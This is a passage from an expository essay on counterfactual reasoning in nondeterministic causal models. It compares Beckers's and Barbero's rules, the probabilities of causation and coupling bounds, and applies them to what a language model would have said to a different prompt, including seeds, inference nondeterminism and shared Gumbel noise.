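| Strong composition | holds | fails | holds |
| Without intervention, only the actual case is possible | fails | holds | holds |
| Consistency | fails | fails | holds |

Beckers objects to Barbero's rule because it violates consistency. Suppose a patient received treatment and recovered. Under Barbero's rule, it is false that she would have recovered had she received the treatment. Researchers who estimate treatment effects regard consistency as fundamental because it connects their data to their counterfactuals by letting them count a treated patient's recovery as her outcome under treatment. Philosophers call this principle conjunction conditionalization. In Lewis's theory, it follows from the assumption that every world is closer to itself than any other world is, which Halpern and Pass list as standard. Beckers also says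 he does not understand how an intervention that changes nothing could change which worlds we consider possible.

Barbero answers that no intervention can really return us to the actual world, because Alice's toss actually had natural causes and the intervention imposes it from outside. That difference is real, but it is equally present in ordinary causal models, which satisfy consistency. The intervention changes why Alice tosses the coin but leaves the coin's own mechanism and its input unchanged.

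Consistency also affects how we define dependence. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, counts a result as counterfactually dependent on X if there is some value of X for which the result might have been different. (In deterministic models "might" can be replaced by "would", which gives the usual definition.) Suppose a patient was certain to recover without a drug but took it anyway, which made her recovery less than certain, and she then recovered. Her recovery did not depend on the drug, since she would have recovered without it. Yet if we combined this definition with Barbero's rule, her recovery would depend on the drug, because she might not have recovered when she took it. Consistency avoids this problem without our having to restrict the definition to values that X did not have.

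Consistency can also settle cases in which the supposition is false. The arbiter drew ticket 1, and we want to know how the coin would have landed if the arbiter had drawn ticket 2.

1. If someone had made Bob toss coin 1, it would have landed heads. This is consistency, since he did toss coin 1 and got heads.
2. If someone had made Bob toss coin 1 and the arbiter had drawn ticket 2, the coin would still have landed heads. Once someone else decides what Bob tosses, the ticket has no influence on the coin.
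3. Now suppose only that the arbiter had drawn ticket 2. Bob would have tossed coin 1. If it might then have landed tails, weak composition implies that it might also have landed tails in the situation of step 2, which we have just ruled out.

So the coin would have landed heads, as it does under Beckers's rule. Barbero already accepts weak composition and the idea that interventions affect only what is downstream, so consistency is the only premise he would have to add to reach this conclusion.

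### The coin toss that decides on a war

Barbero's main defense is that we use counterfactuals to make decisions. Suppose the Swiss government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg, with tails meaning war. It lands heads, so there is no war. Under Beckers's rule, it is true that if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been no war. A policymaker who relied on this would conclude that tossing a coin is a good way to decide policy toward Luxembourg. Under Barbero's rule, the toss might have led to war, which the government needs to know before it tosses again. Barbero concludes that only his version preserves the predictive power of causal statements. He suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be the philosophical kind and his own the practical kind.

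In discussing Bob's two coins, Barbero states the assumption behind this argument, which is that we usually take the future behavior of a mechanism as a reliable guide to its counterfactual behavior. Beckers rejects this assumption for random mechanisms, because "If Alice had tossed the coin" is about the toss that she actually made, while a claim about what would happen if she tossed it again is a prediction about another toss. Barbero also credits Beckers with a further rejoinder, that counterfactuals concern the past and it may be only a lucky accident that they help us to predict the future when the laws are deterministic. They help in that case because a deterministic mechanism gives the same result whenever its causes have the same values, so what is true of the last toss is true of the next one, whereas a random mechanism can give different results.

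The rejoinder is convincing, partly because of how Barbero himself treats the two planets. Suppose that tomorrow Alice will jump and Bob will toss his coin again. Tomorrow's coin may land tails, but under Barbero's rule, if Alice had jumped yesterday, yesterday's coin would still have landed heads. Barbero is right to keep that result fixed, because the question is about yesterday's toss. It is then hard to see why the result of Alice's toss should not stay fixed when the question is about her toss. If every counterfactual also had to serve as a prediction, no random result could stay fixed, and we would be back to Halpern's rule.

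Barbero is right that the two questions are easy to confuse and that decisions usually depend on the prediction. For example, running a language model again on a prompt it has already answered amounts to a new coin toss.

### One world, one context or a whole model

The Swiss government can still get its warning from Beckers's theory. Beckers distinguishes three levels at which we can judge a counterfactual:

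- A *world* is a complete description of one case, including the background conditions and everything that happened.
- A *context* consists of the background conditions alone. A would-counterfactual is true in a context if it is true in every world that could arise from those conditions.
- In a whole *model*, a would-counterfactual is true if it is true in every world that the laws allow, whatever the background conditions.

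Suppose that Alice has either an ordinary coin or a coin with two heads, and that which one she has is a background condition. She may or may not toss it. In fact she had the ordinary coin, tossed it and got heads. Consider the claim "If Alice had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads":

| Where we judge the claim | Verdict under Beckers's rule |
|---|---|
| The actual world (ordinary coin, tossed, heads) | true |
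| The context in which she has the ordinary coin | false |
| The context in which she has the two-headed coin | true |
| The whole model | false |

The claim is false both in the context of the ordinary coin and in the whole model, because each also includes a world where Alice tossed the coin and got tails.

Beckers proves that for claims about a context or a whole model, the actualized refinement gives the same answers as the original laws. The refinement records how each mechanism behaved in one world, and the worlds of a context together include every behavior the laws allow. Barbero's extra condition likewise makes no difference if we apply his rule to all the worlds of a context together. So the three rules disagree only about single worlds. Barbero remarks that the puzzle about Bob's two coins does not arise in the framework of Halpern's original paper, where each statement in effect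 concerns all the states compatible with certain background conditions. He takes this as a sign of how little that framework can express.

Before the Swiss government tosses its coin, there is no result to hold fixed, so the useful question is what might happen given the background conditions. There might be war. After the coin has landed heads, it is also true that this toss would not have led to war. These statements don't conflict, because the first is about the background conditions and the second is about this particular toss.

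With ordinary equations in a loop-free model, the difference between a world and a context disappears. The background conditions determine everything that happens, so each context contains exactly one world, and a claim is true in the context exactly when it is true in that world. The refinement has no effect either, because every law already returns a single value. This is why the standard definition of a counterfactual can mention the background conditions and leave out what actually happened. (Contexts and whole models still differ, because other background conditions can lead to other results.)

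As far as Beckers knows, nobody had previously noticed the difference between judging a claim in a world and judging it in a context. He thinks Halpern moved from the first to the second without remarking on it. A counterfactual is in effect about a single world in Halpern's 2000 work on ordinary loop-free models, but about a context in the logic of the generalized models that Halpern later developed with Peters.

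## The probability of a counterfactual when the mechanism is random

Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half of the patients who receive a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't receive it. Relational laws don't determine what share of patients would recover with the treatment but not without it, because they give only sets of possible outcomes. The trial's probabilities don't determine this share either because, as with the loan model, two opposite explanations fit the same rates. If half of the patients recover with or without treatment and the rest never do, the share is 0. If the treatment cures half of the patients and keeps the other half from recovering, the share is 0.5. A population that mixes these kinds of patients can have any share in between.

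### What a trial leaves open

Let p be the probability of recovery with treatment, q the probability without it, and s the share of patients who would recover only with treatment. Everyone belongs in one of four cells:

| | Recovers without treatment | Doesn't recover without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers with treatment | p − s | s | p |
| Doesn't recover with it | q − p + s | 1 − q − s | 1 − p |
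| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals. Once we choose s, the other three cells follow by subtraction, and the only further requirement is that no cell is negative. So s must be at least 0 and at least p − q, and it can't exceed p or 1 − q:

$$\max(0,\ p-q)\ \le\ s\ \le\ \min(p,\ 1-q)$$

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) describe these limits as Fréchet bounds, a standard result about joint probabilities. The width of the range is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, so the trial is least informative when both probabilities are one half. If 90 percent recover with treatment and 20 percent without it, s must lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

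Filling in the table means choosing a *coupling*, a joint distribution for two random outcomes that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. Using the same random number for both prompts, as in the loan example, produces a coupling, and so does adding the same Gumbel noise under both. The approval rates in the loan example were 0.45 and 0.55, so under any coupling the share of runs that change from refusal to approval must lie between 0.10 and 0.55. The two ways of ordering the tokens happened to produce these two extremes.

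Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that records of patients who choose whether to be treated can narrow the range. Suppose that outside the trial half of the patients choose the treatment, and that everyone recovers, treated or not. Those who choose the treatment all recover with it, and they make up half of the population. Since only half of all patients would recover with treatment, none of the others would. By the same reasoning, none of those who choose treatment would recover without it. So s is exactly 0.5, whereas the trial alone allowed anything from 0 to 0.5.

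A court would usually ask instead how probable it is that a patient who took the treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. This is the *probability of necessity*. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment. In a randomized trial the probability of necessity equals s/p, so in the half-and-half case it could be anything from 0 to 1.

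### Pearl's response variables

Pearl's method assumes that a deterministic model lies behind the probabilities. To construct one, we give each variable an extra background cause called a *response variable*, which Pearl developed with Alexander Balke in 1994. Its value is a function that specifies an effect for every setting of the direct causes. For the treatment there are four such functions: recover either way, never recover, recover only with treatment, and recover only without it. These are the four cells of the table. A patient's response variable determines which cell she is in, and the equation for recovery applies her function to the treatment she gets. All the chance is now in the background causes, so we can use Pearl's three steps.

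Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, note that a two-valued variable with n two-valued causes has $2^{2^n}$ possible functions, or 16 for two causes and 256 for three.

Any distribution over the four functions is acceptable if it reproduces p and q, and each such distribution, or coupling, gives a different deterministic model. Pearl holds that one of these models is true, so the probability of a counterfactual has a definite value, though we may have to report a range.

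A larger trial would not determine the coupling, because different couplings can produce the same observable data, as *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves. The usual assumption that the background causes of different variables are independent does not determine it either. That assumption makes the patient's response to treatment independent of whatever led her to take it. But her results with and without treatment come from the same background cause, and *Causal Inference* (2025) points out that they may still depend on each other in any way.

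### The independence assumption

Galhotra and Halpern obtain a single answer by assuming more about the mechanisms. They work with causal Bayesian networks, which consist of a causal graph and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes. They make two independence assumptions:

- The mechanisms of different variables are independent of each other. Halpern and a colleague had already shown that this is equivalent to the independence assumptions built into any Bayesian network.
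- The results that one mechanism would give under different settings of its causes are independent too. An ordinary Bayesian network never needs this assumption, because only one setting occurs in any actual case.

With both assumptions, every counterfactual statement has exactly one probability. The share of patients who would recover only with treatment is the probability of recovering with it times the probability of not recovering without it:

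$$s = p(1-q)$$

In the half-and-half trial this is 0.25. The table compares it with the bounds for a few other trials.

| p | q | Lowest possible s | s with independence | Highest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Beckers reached the same formula from the actualized refinement. In its probabilistic version, we give the actual result probability 1 for the actual values of the causes and leave all the other probabilities alone. With $pa$ and $y$ again standing for the actual causes and the actual result,

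$$P^{\text{refined}}(Y=y^* \mid pa') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } pa'=pa \text{ and } y^*=y \\ 0 & \text{if } pa'=pa \text{ and } y^*\neq y \\ P(Y=y^* \mid pa') & \text{if } pa' \neq pa \end{cases}$$

After refining every mechanism this way, we intervene and compute as usual. We find s by applying the rule to each kind of patient and averaging the results. Let r be the share of patients who receive the treatment.

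| Actual case | Share of patients | Probability of recovery with treatment | Probability of no recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | rp | 1 | 1 − q |
| Treated, did not recover | r(1 − p) | 0 | 1 − q |
| Untreated, recovered | (1 − r)q | p | 0 |
| Untreated, did not recover | (1 − r)(1 − q) | p | 1 |

Beckers treats the two counterfactuals as independent given the actual case, so we multiply the entries in each row and add the products. The two middle rows contribute nothing. The other two contribute rp(1 − q) and (1 − r)p(1 − q), which sum to p(1 − q) for any value of r.

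The refinement also avoids an error in Pearl's treatment of Bayesian networks. Pearl wrote that abduction, action and prediction work for these networks without response variables, but Beckers showed in 2023 that they don't. Galhotra and Halpern give a counterexample that amounts to one toss of a fair coin. The coin lands heads, and we ask for the probability that it landed heads, given that it did. Abduction updates only the background conditions, which were already known, and prediction then tosses the coin again, so the procedure returns one half, while the refinement gives 1.

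In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (December 2025), Beckers adds a third way of deriving p(1 − q). Each patient has two separate background variables, one for her result with treatment and one for her result without it, instead of one response variable. The actual treatment determines which of them we see. Background variables in a structural causal model of this kind are independent by definition, so only one coupling is possible. Beckers proves that this version always agrees with Galhotra and Halpern's. It also agrees with his own earlier version on the probability of any single counterfactual given some evidence, and on the probabilities of necessity, of sufficiency, and of both together (which is s).

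Beckers's earlier definition gives different probabilities for some compound statements. Take an untreated patient who did not recover, and the claim that with treatment she would have recovered and that with treatment she would not have recovered. In the version with two background variables, this claim has probability 0, because her result with treatment is one or the other. The earlier definition multiplies the probabilities of the two parts and gives p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if p is one half. Beckers explains that the earlier definition treats the sentence as two separate claims, each with its own probability, and he leaves open which reading is better. Zero seems right for the probability of a conjunction, because under the multiplication rule "she would have recovered with treatment" has probability p, but the same claim stated twice has probability p². The product p(1 − p) is the probability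 that one imagined treatment would succeed and a second, separate one would fail.

### When a cause is missing

The formula p(1 − q) depends on causal completeness. This is stronger than the more familiar condition of *causal sufficiency*, which rules out only missing common causes of two or more variables in the model. A randomized trial rules out common causes of treatment and recovery. But a patient's general health still affects her recovery, so a model that omits it is incomplete.

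Suppose half of the patients are sturdy and recover with probability 0.8, and the other half are frail and recover with probability 0.2, whether or not they are treated. The overall recovery rate is still one half with or without treatment. Within each group, the formula gives 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2 for the sturdy patients and 0.2 × 0.8 for the frail), so s is 0.16 rather than 0.25. Suppose instead that half of the patients carry a gene that affects how they respond to treatment. Carriers recover with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.2 if not, and non-carriers recover with probability 0.2 if treated and 0.8 if not. The overall rates are the same again, but s is 0.64 among carriers and 0.04 among non-carriers, which averages to 0.34.

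In general, if B is a patient's own chance of recovery with treatment and C is her chance without it, then

$$s = p(1-q) - \text{Cov}(B, C)$$

The covariance is positive if patients with a good chance under treatment tend to have a good chance without it, and negative if they tend to have a bad chance without it. Treating an incomplete model as complete is equivalent to assuming that the covariance is zero.

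Galhotra and Halpern's formula for the probability of necessity takes the other causes into account directly. If c stands for a setting of all the causes of recovery apart from the treatment, then

$$\text{PN} = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{treated, recovered}) \cdot P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{untreated}, c)$$

A treated patient who recovered is sturdy with probability 0.8, so the probability that she would not have recovered without treatment is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Without the information about health, the probability would be 0.5. Each term is a conditional probability, which we can estimate without an experiment only if we can observe all the other causes.

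If we place no limits on the missing causes, the probability of the counterfactual can again lie anywhere in the full range. Watson and Beckers prove that random mechanisms with unrestricted hidden causes allow exactly the same couplings as deterministic ones, so the bounds based only on the data are the same. Giving up determinism therefore does not narrow the range, and the single answer comes entirely from assuming that no causes are missing.

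Watson and Beckers study weaker assumptions in between, one of which is that no hidden cause ever makes the result certain. If every patient has a chance of recovery between 0.1 and 0.9, both with and without treatment, then their bounds for the half-and-half trial narrow from [0, 0.5] to [0.09, 0.41]. A deterministic model cannot satisfy this assumption, because it gives every patient a chance of 0 or 1 once we include all the background causes.

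Researchers often assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the treatment never prevents a recovery, but this assumption suits random mechanisms badly. It sets one cell of the table to zero and so fixes s at p − q. If a patient has some chance of recovering without treatment and some chance of not recovering with it, independence implies some chance of both, which monotonicity rules out. Monotonicity therefore requires that every patient either is certain to recover with treatment or has no chance of recovering without it.

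The patients who chose their own treatment and all recovered show that a model can be incomplete without any sign of it in the trial. The independence formula gives 0.25 for them, while the true share is 0.5. Something evidently guided their choices, and once we include it in the model, everyone's chances are 0 or 1 and the formula gives the right answer within each group. Beckers observes that we can always make a model complete in theory by adding one variable that stands for all the missing causes. This helps little if we cannot observe the variable.

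### Random models of a deterministic world

Beckers argues that a complete model can be indeterministic even if the world is deterministic, so the independence formula can apply outside quantum physics. His argument requires a model's variables to be *realistic*. Each must stand for a property that actually exists and that we understand, and it must be possible to set the variables in any combination.

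A small version of his example has a cause U that can be 1, 2 or 3, and an effect Y that copies it. We assume U is fundamental, meaning that each of its values describes a state with no finer distinctions. We can describe the cause more coarsely with a variable Z that is 1 if U is 1 and 0 otherwise. If Z is 0, Y may be 2 or 3, so the law for Y given Z is random. To make it deterministic again while keeping Z, we would need another variable W that tells these two cases apart. But we must be able to combine any value of W with any value of Z, so W also needs two possible values when Z is 1. In that case U is 1, and by assumption there is no further difference for W to describe, so W can't be realistic.

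Beckers argues that the obvious reply, using U in place of Z, helps in practice only if someone can state which variables are appropriate without presupposing the result. For many everyday concepts, such as inflation or civil war, nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as instances, so there may be no finer variable to use.

We could also try to derive the coarse model's answers from the fine model. Suppose U was 1, and we ask what Y would have been if Z had been 0. We can use the fine model to work out what would have happened if U had been 2 or if it had been 3, but setting Z to 0 could mean either, so we would need a probability for each. Pearl concluded in 2017 that any precise answer to a similar problem within a single model has to rely on ad hoc metaphysical assumptions.

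The argument succeeds against the claim that every realistic model has a realistic deterministic extension, provided that there is a fundamental level of description. But it gives less support to the independence formula, because a coarse description can also violate the *Markov condition*, which Beckers's account needs. This condition says that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects can tell us more about it. Beckers gives a counterexample with a cause X between 1 and 100 and two effects that copy it. Suppose we record only whether X is at most 40, and it is. The first effect is then 10 with probability 1/40. But if we learn that the second effect is 10, the first is certainly 10 too. Beckers says that he doesn't know how to extend his account to models like this one. He presents the account as applying to Markov models, and doesn't claim that all realistic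 models are Markov.

### Dawid's objection

Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that we should do without counterfactuals. He thinks we can study the effects of causes by comparing probabilities under different decisions, and that a theory like Pearl's adds assumptions that no evidence supports. He and Vanessa Didelez later applied this criticism to response variables. If a response variable stands for real attributes of a patient, we could predict her result without error under either treatment by measuring those attributes, which is a very strong form of determinism. If it is only a label, such as her name, it always exists but is uninformative. Pearl once wrote that it might stand for either, and Beckers thinks this overlooks a fundamental difference.

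Dawid also concluded that counterfactuals have no meaning where there is no realistic response variable. Beckers accepts the criticism but rejects this conclusion. We can leave out the response variable and still ask about the actual patient, since we know the mechanism's probabilities and how it behaved in her case. The method also partly answers Dawid's complaint that data cannot determine Pearl's counterfactual probabilities, because in a complete model p(1 − q) contains only quantities that a trial can measure.

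Beckers can even cite Dawid in support. In the same 2000 article, Dawid briefly considered models that contain all the relevant factors, and suggested treating outcomes in different "universes" as independent given those factors. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defended counterfactuals in a published reply, made the same assumption. The idea of random counterfactual outcomes is older than this exchange, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) cites work on it by Greenland from 1987 and by Robins and Greenland from 1989.

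A follower of Dawid could correctly object that, for a single mechanism, p(1 − q) adds nothing to p and q. A treated patient who recovered would have had probability q of recovering without treatment, the same as anyone else with the same causes. The counterfactual adds information when there are several mechanisms and some of them keep their actual inputs. If the arbiter had drawn ticket 2, Bob would have tossed the same coin and it would certainly have landed heads, whereas in a fresh experiment with ticket 2, a fair coin lands heads only half the time.

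### Discovery or convention

For Beckers, only one of a patient's two background variables corresponds to anything real, the one for her actual treatment. The other is an artifact of writing the model in deterministic form. So is the assumption that the two are independent, which serves "as a formal tool" to make the unreal variable irrelevant. Galhotra and Halpern consider the assumption reasonable when we can observe all the causes of a variable and those causes screen it off from everything else. But screening off concerns the influence of other variables, and doesn't by itself establish how one mechanism's results under two different settings are related. Frequencies can't establish this either, because the two results never occur together.

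Sometimes, though, we can find out about the dependence. Beckers cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. One gun has six chambers, the other has seven, and each holds one bullet. The player spins the cylinder before firing. Gelman and Mikhaeil take the outcomes for the two guns to be independent, whether the spins are truly random or we just can't predict them. The probability that the first gun would kill the player and the second would not is then 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7. Independence is plausible here because the cylinders are spun separately. If a single motor spun both cylinders, the outcomes might be linked, and the probability could be anywhere from 1/42 to 1/6. An engineer could examine the motor to find out whether the outcomes were linked, and how.

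Whether to treat the actual and counterfactual outcomes as independent depends on whether both cases could share a source of randomness. If they could, the coupling between the outcomes depends on how the mechanism uses that source, and independence may be false. If they could not, independence is a convention, but a well-motivated one. Under any other coupling, a patient's recovery with treatment would be evidence about what would have happened without it, and in a complete model there is no remaining fact for it to be evidence about.

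In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) put a joint probability distribution directly on pairs of worlds, one actual and one counterfactual, and leave the coupling open. The two worlds may be independent, fully synchronized, or anything in between. If a fair coin is tossed in both worlds, we can make the tosses independent by giving each of the four pairs of results probability 1/4, or synchronize them by giving heads in both worlds and tails in both worlds probability 1/2 each. Neither choice is mathematically more correct.

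One of their examples lies between the extremes. Patients with a certain disease survive with probability 0.9 in either world. The worlds share the patient's underlying health but not the other influences on survival:

| | Survives in the counterfactual world | Dies in the counterfactual world |
|---|---|---|
| Survives in the actual world | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dies in the actual world | 0.01 | 0.09 |

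A patient who died would have survived in the other world with probability 0.1. With independent worlds, this probability would have been 0.9.

Park and colleagues object that structural causal models make the two worlds as similar as possible, since both share all their background values. The background values are identical, but the outcomes need not be similar, because response variables can produce any coupling of a patient's two results, including independence and complete opposition.

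Their framework is also more general because it doesn't require consistency, the principle that setting a cause to its actual value preserves the actual result. In their revision class example, a student attended and passed the exam. If someone had forced the student to attend, the probability of passing would have been about 0.91. Under Beckers's rule it would have been 1, as long as nothing else that affects the exam had changed.

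This freedom lets us describe cases where the independence assumption is false, such as patients whose unrecorded health is the same in both worlds. But we then have to find the joint distribution some other way, usually from knowledge of what the worlds have in common. In another of their examples, both worlds share a telescope that may be faulty. On a clear night, only a faulty telescope can prevent an astronomer from seeing a certain star, so if the sky is clear in both worlds, the astronomer sees the star in both or in neither.

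## What a language model would have said to a different prompt

Because people wrote the program that samples a language model's tokens, we can inspect it to see what the actual case and the imagined one would have in common, whereas with a patient we can usually only guess. But we can turn that program into a causal model in several ways, and these lead to different conclusions about what the language model would have said.

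Take a reply that consists of a single token, A, B or C, and suppose that changing the prompt swaps the probabilities of A and B:

| Token | Actual prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The table doesn't determine how likely it is that the model would have given the same token to the other prompt, because any coupling of the two columns is compatible with it. A token can't come up under both prompts more often than the smaller of its two probabilities, so the chance of agreement is at most 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. It could be as low as 0.

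### Ideal draws

Beckers treats every token as a truly random draw, with no seed or random number determining it. A token's direct causes are the prompt and all earlier tokens, and its law is the table of probabilities that the network computes from them. The actualized refinement changes each law only for the actual prompt and the actual earlier tokens, where it gives the actual token probability 1. We make this refinement first and then change the prompt.

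1. The only cause of the first token is the prompt, which is no longer the actual one. The refined entry doesn't apply, so the token has its ordinary probabilities under the new prompt.
2. The second token depends on the prompt and the first token. Even if the first token happens to come out the same as before, the prompt is different, so the ordinary probabilities apply again.
3. The prompt is also a direct cause of every later token, so the refinement never has any effect.

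If x and y are the actual prompt and reply, and x* is any different prompt, the probability that the reply would have been y* is therefore

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*. To find out what the model might have said, we run it on the other prompt, and the actual reply tells us nothing. In the example, the actual token and the imagined one are independent, so the chance that they agree is

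$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

The one exception is a prompt identical to the actual one. All the refined entries then apply, so the reply would certainly have been the same, even though a second run may well give a different one. Adding a stray comma that left all three probabilities unchanged would lower the chance of getting the same token from 1 to 0.38 (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). This sudden jump, the least intuitive feature of the simple semantics, comes from treating a mechanism's results under different causes as independent.

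The derivation works because every token depends on the whole text before it. In many models of medical treatment, though, the patient's next state depends only on her current state and treatment. If an imagined course of treatment brought her back to the state she was actually in at that time, and her treatment from then on matched her actual treatment, the refinement would determine what happened next. Beckers notes that the simple semantics doesn't hold for such models.

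For language models, Pearl's three levels give the same number. The share of approvals among prompts that name group B equals the share after someone rewrites prompts to name it, and both equal the probability that this refused application would have been approved had it named group B. Beckers adds that the three still differ in meaning, since only the last is about what might have happened in a case that actually turned out differently.

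Anyone with access to a model can use this method, even on commercial models whose samplers are secret. For yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, a moderate number of runs gives a good estimate of the whole distribution of answers. For long texts, nobody can estimate the probability of each reply, but every run still gives one valid example of what the model might have said.

### The program that actually runs

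Computers rarely have access to true randomness. A pseudo-random number generator starts from a number called the seed, which may come from the clock or the source code, and computes a sequence of numbers that look random. The reply is therefore a function of the prompt and the seed, so we can apply Pearl's method by keeping the seed, changing the prompt and recomputing the reply.

The result depends on how the sampler turns a random number into a token. If the sampler draws a single number between 0 and 1, assigns each token a segment of that interval, and picks the token whose segment contains the number, then the order of the tokens affects the result, as it did for the loan decision. The table shows where each token's segment ends.

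| Order of tokens | Actual prompt | Other prompt | Chance of the same token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A to 0.5, B to 0.8, C to 1 | A to 0.3, B to 0.8, C to 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.80 |
| A, C, B | A to 0.5, C to 0.7, B to 1 | A to 0.3, C to 0.5, B to 1 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.60 |
| Most likely first | A to 0.5, B to 0.8, C to 1 | B to 0.5, A to 0.8, C to 1 | 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.20 |

In the order A, C, B, the two pieces for C don't overlap, so C never comes up under both prompts. If the sampler re-sorts the tokens for each prompt, A and B swap places, and agreement is even less likely than with independent draws.

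The counterfactual has a definite answer if we know the seed. Even if we don't, we can infer something about the random number from the actual token. If the tokens are ordered A, B, C and the model produced A, the random number was below 0.5. The other prompt would then have produced A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and could not have produced C. The simple semantics instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

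Beckers grants that this is literally true of the program, but thinks it is not what people mean when they ask about a language model. If the seed comes from the clock, the question "What would the model most likely have said to the other prompt?" can have an entirely different answer from "What would it most likely have said to the other prompt if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday?" Computer scientists usually define the meaning of a probabilistic program by its distributions and leave out how the machine generates its random numbers, and he proposes to do the same here.

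This is a good reason not to identify a language model with one run of one program, but a weaker reason to ignore the program when the question is about one run. If a bank's system refused an application at a certain second, the clock and the code are facts about that case, and we could know them, whereas nobody could know a patient's response variable.

Beckers also makes the practical objection that a language model keeps no record of its past draws. But LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, that lets users set a seed for each request and get repeatable output even at positive temperatures. An operator who recorded the seed could later run the other prompt with it.

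Even then, sharing random numbers has a limitation, because each number is tied to a position in the text. If the new reply has one extra word near the start, the model samples every later word with a number that the original run used for a different word. After such a shift, the shared numbers do little to keep the two replies similar.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply

At temperature 0 the seed is irrelevant, so running the other prompt should show what the model would have said to it. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that commercial services don't reliably repeat their replies even at this setting. In one of its tests, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different replies.

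Part of the explanation is that computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Many people therefore blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models, which carry out many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order.

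According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), that account is incomplete, because the individual routines can give identical results every time for inputs of the same shape. The shape varies because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. The rounding in one user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that this is the main reason nearly all such services are unpredictable, and that it also affects servers without GPUs. When the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were the same.

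*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the replies. The problem is worst in models that write out long reasoning, where a tiny rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reply. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, so that batches could not vary, and examined the effect of reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can also change the rounding.

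*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in the probabilities themselves. This variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and largest for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The server's workload is therefore fairly unlikely to change a clear-cut loan decision, but it may change a close one.

Even at temperature 0, the reply is a function of the prompt and several conditions that the user can't see. The counterfactual question has a definite answer only if we hold those conditions fixed. An auditor who runs the other prompt when the server is less busy has changed more than the prompt, and a causal model that leaves out the batch is, strictly speaking, incomplete.

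Operators can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the server. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's repeatable mode, compared with 61.5 percent in Thinking Machines Lab's original version. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced a batch of eleven onto the slower routines and cut the server's total output by 56 percent. Such slowdowns may be why operators mostly reserve the mode for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the slowdown by controlling the shapes of the calculations instead of rewriting all the routines. It produces repeatable output with 15 to 324 percent more throughput than the earlier method.

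### Sharing Gumbel noise

Chatzi and colleagues replace the usual sampler with one designed for counterfactuals. For each position in the text, it draws a separate noise value $g_v$ for every token v in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and chooses the largest sum:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \left(\log p_v + g_v\right)$$

The noise has a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the maximum of many random quantities. We can generate it from a uniform random number u as −log(−log u). With this noise, each token is selected with probability exactly $p_v$, so the output distribution does not change.

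To find the counterfactual reply, Chatzi and colleagues reuse the noise:

1. While the model writes the actual reply, save the state of the random number generator at every position.
2. Give the network the other prompt, and let it compute new probabilities for the first token.
3. Restore the saved state for that position, regenerate the same noise values, add them to the new log-probabilities and choose the largest sum.
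4. Append the token and go on to the next position, until the reply ends.

Saving the generator's state takes little memory (sixteen integers per position in one common software library), whereas saving the noise would take one number for every token in the vocabulary.

For the three-token example, it helps to rewrite the rule as a race. Let $e_v = \exp(-g_v)$, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Choosing the largest sum is the same as choosing the smallest value of $e_v / p_v$, so we can treat this value as token v's finishing time. Token i wins under both prompts if, for every other token j,

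$$e_j > m_j\, e_i, \qquad m_j = \max\!\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i},\ \frac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)$$

where p and p′ are the probabilities under the actual and the other prompt. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds a value t with probability $e^{-t}$. We multiply these probabilities for all the other tokens and average over $e_i$:

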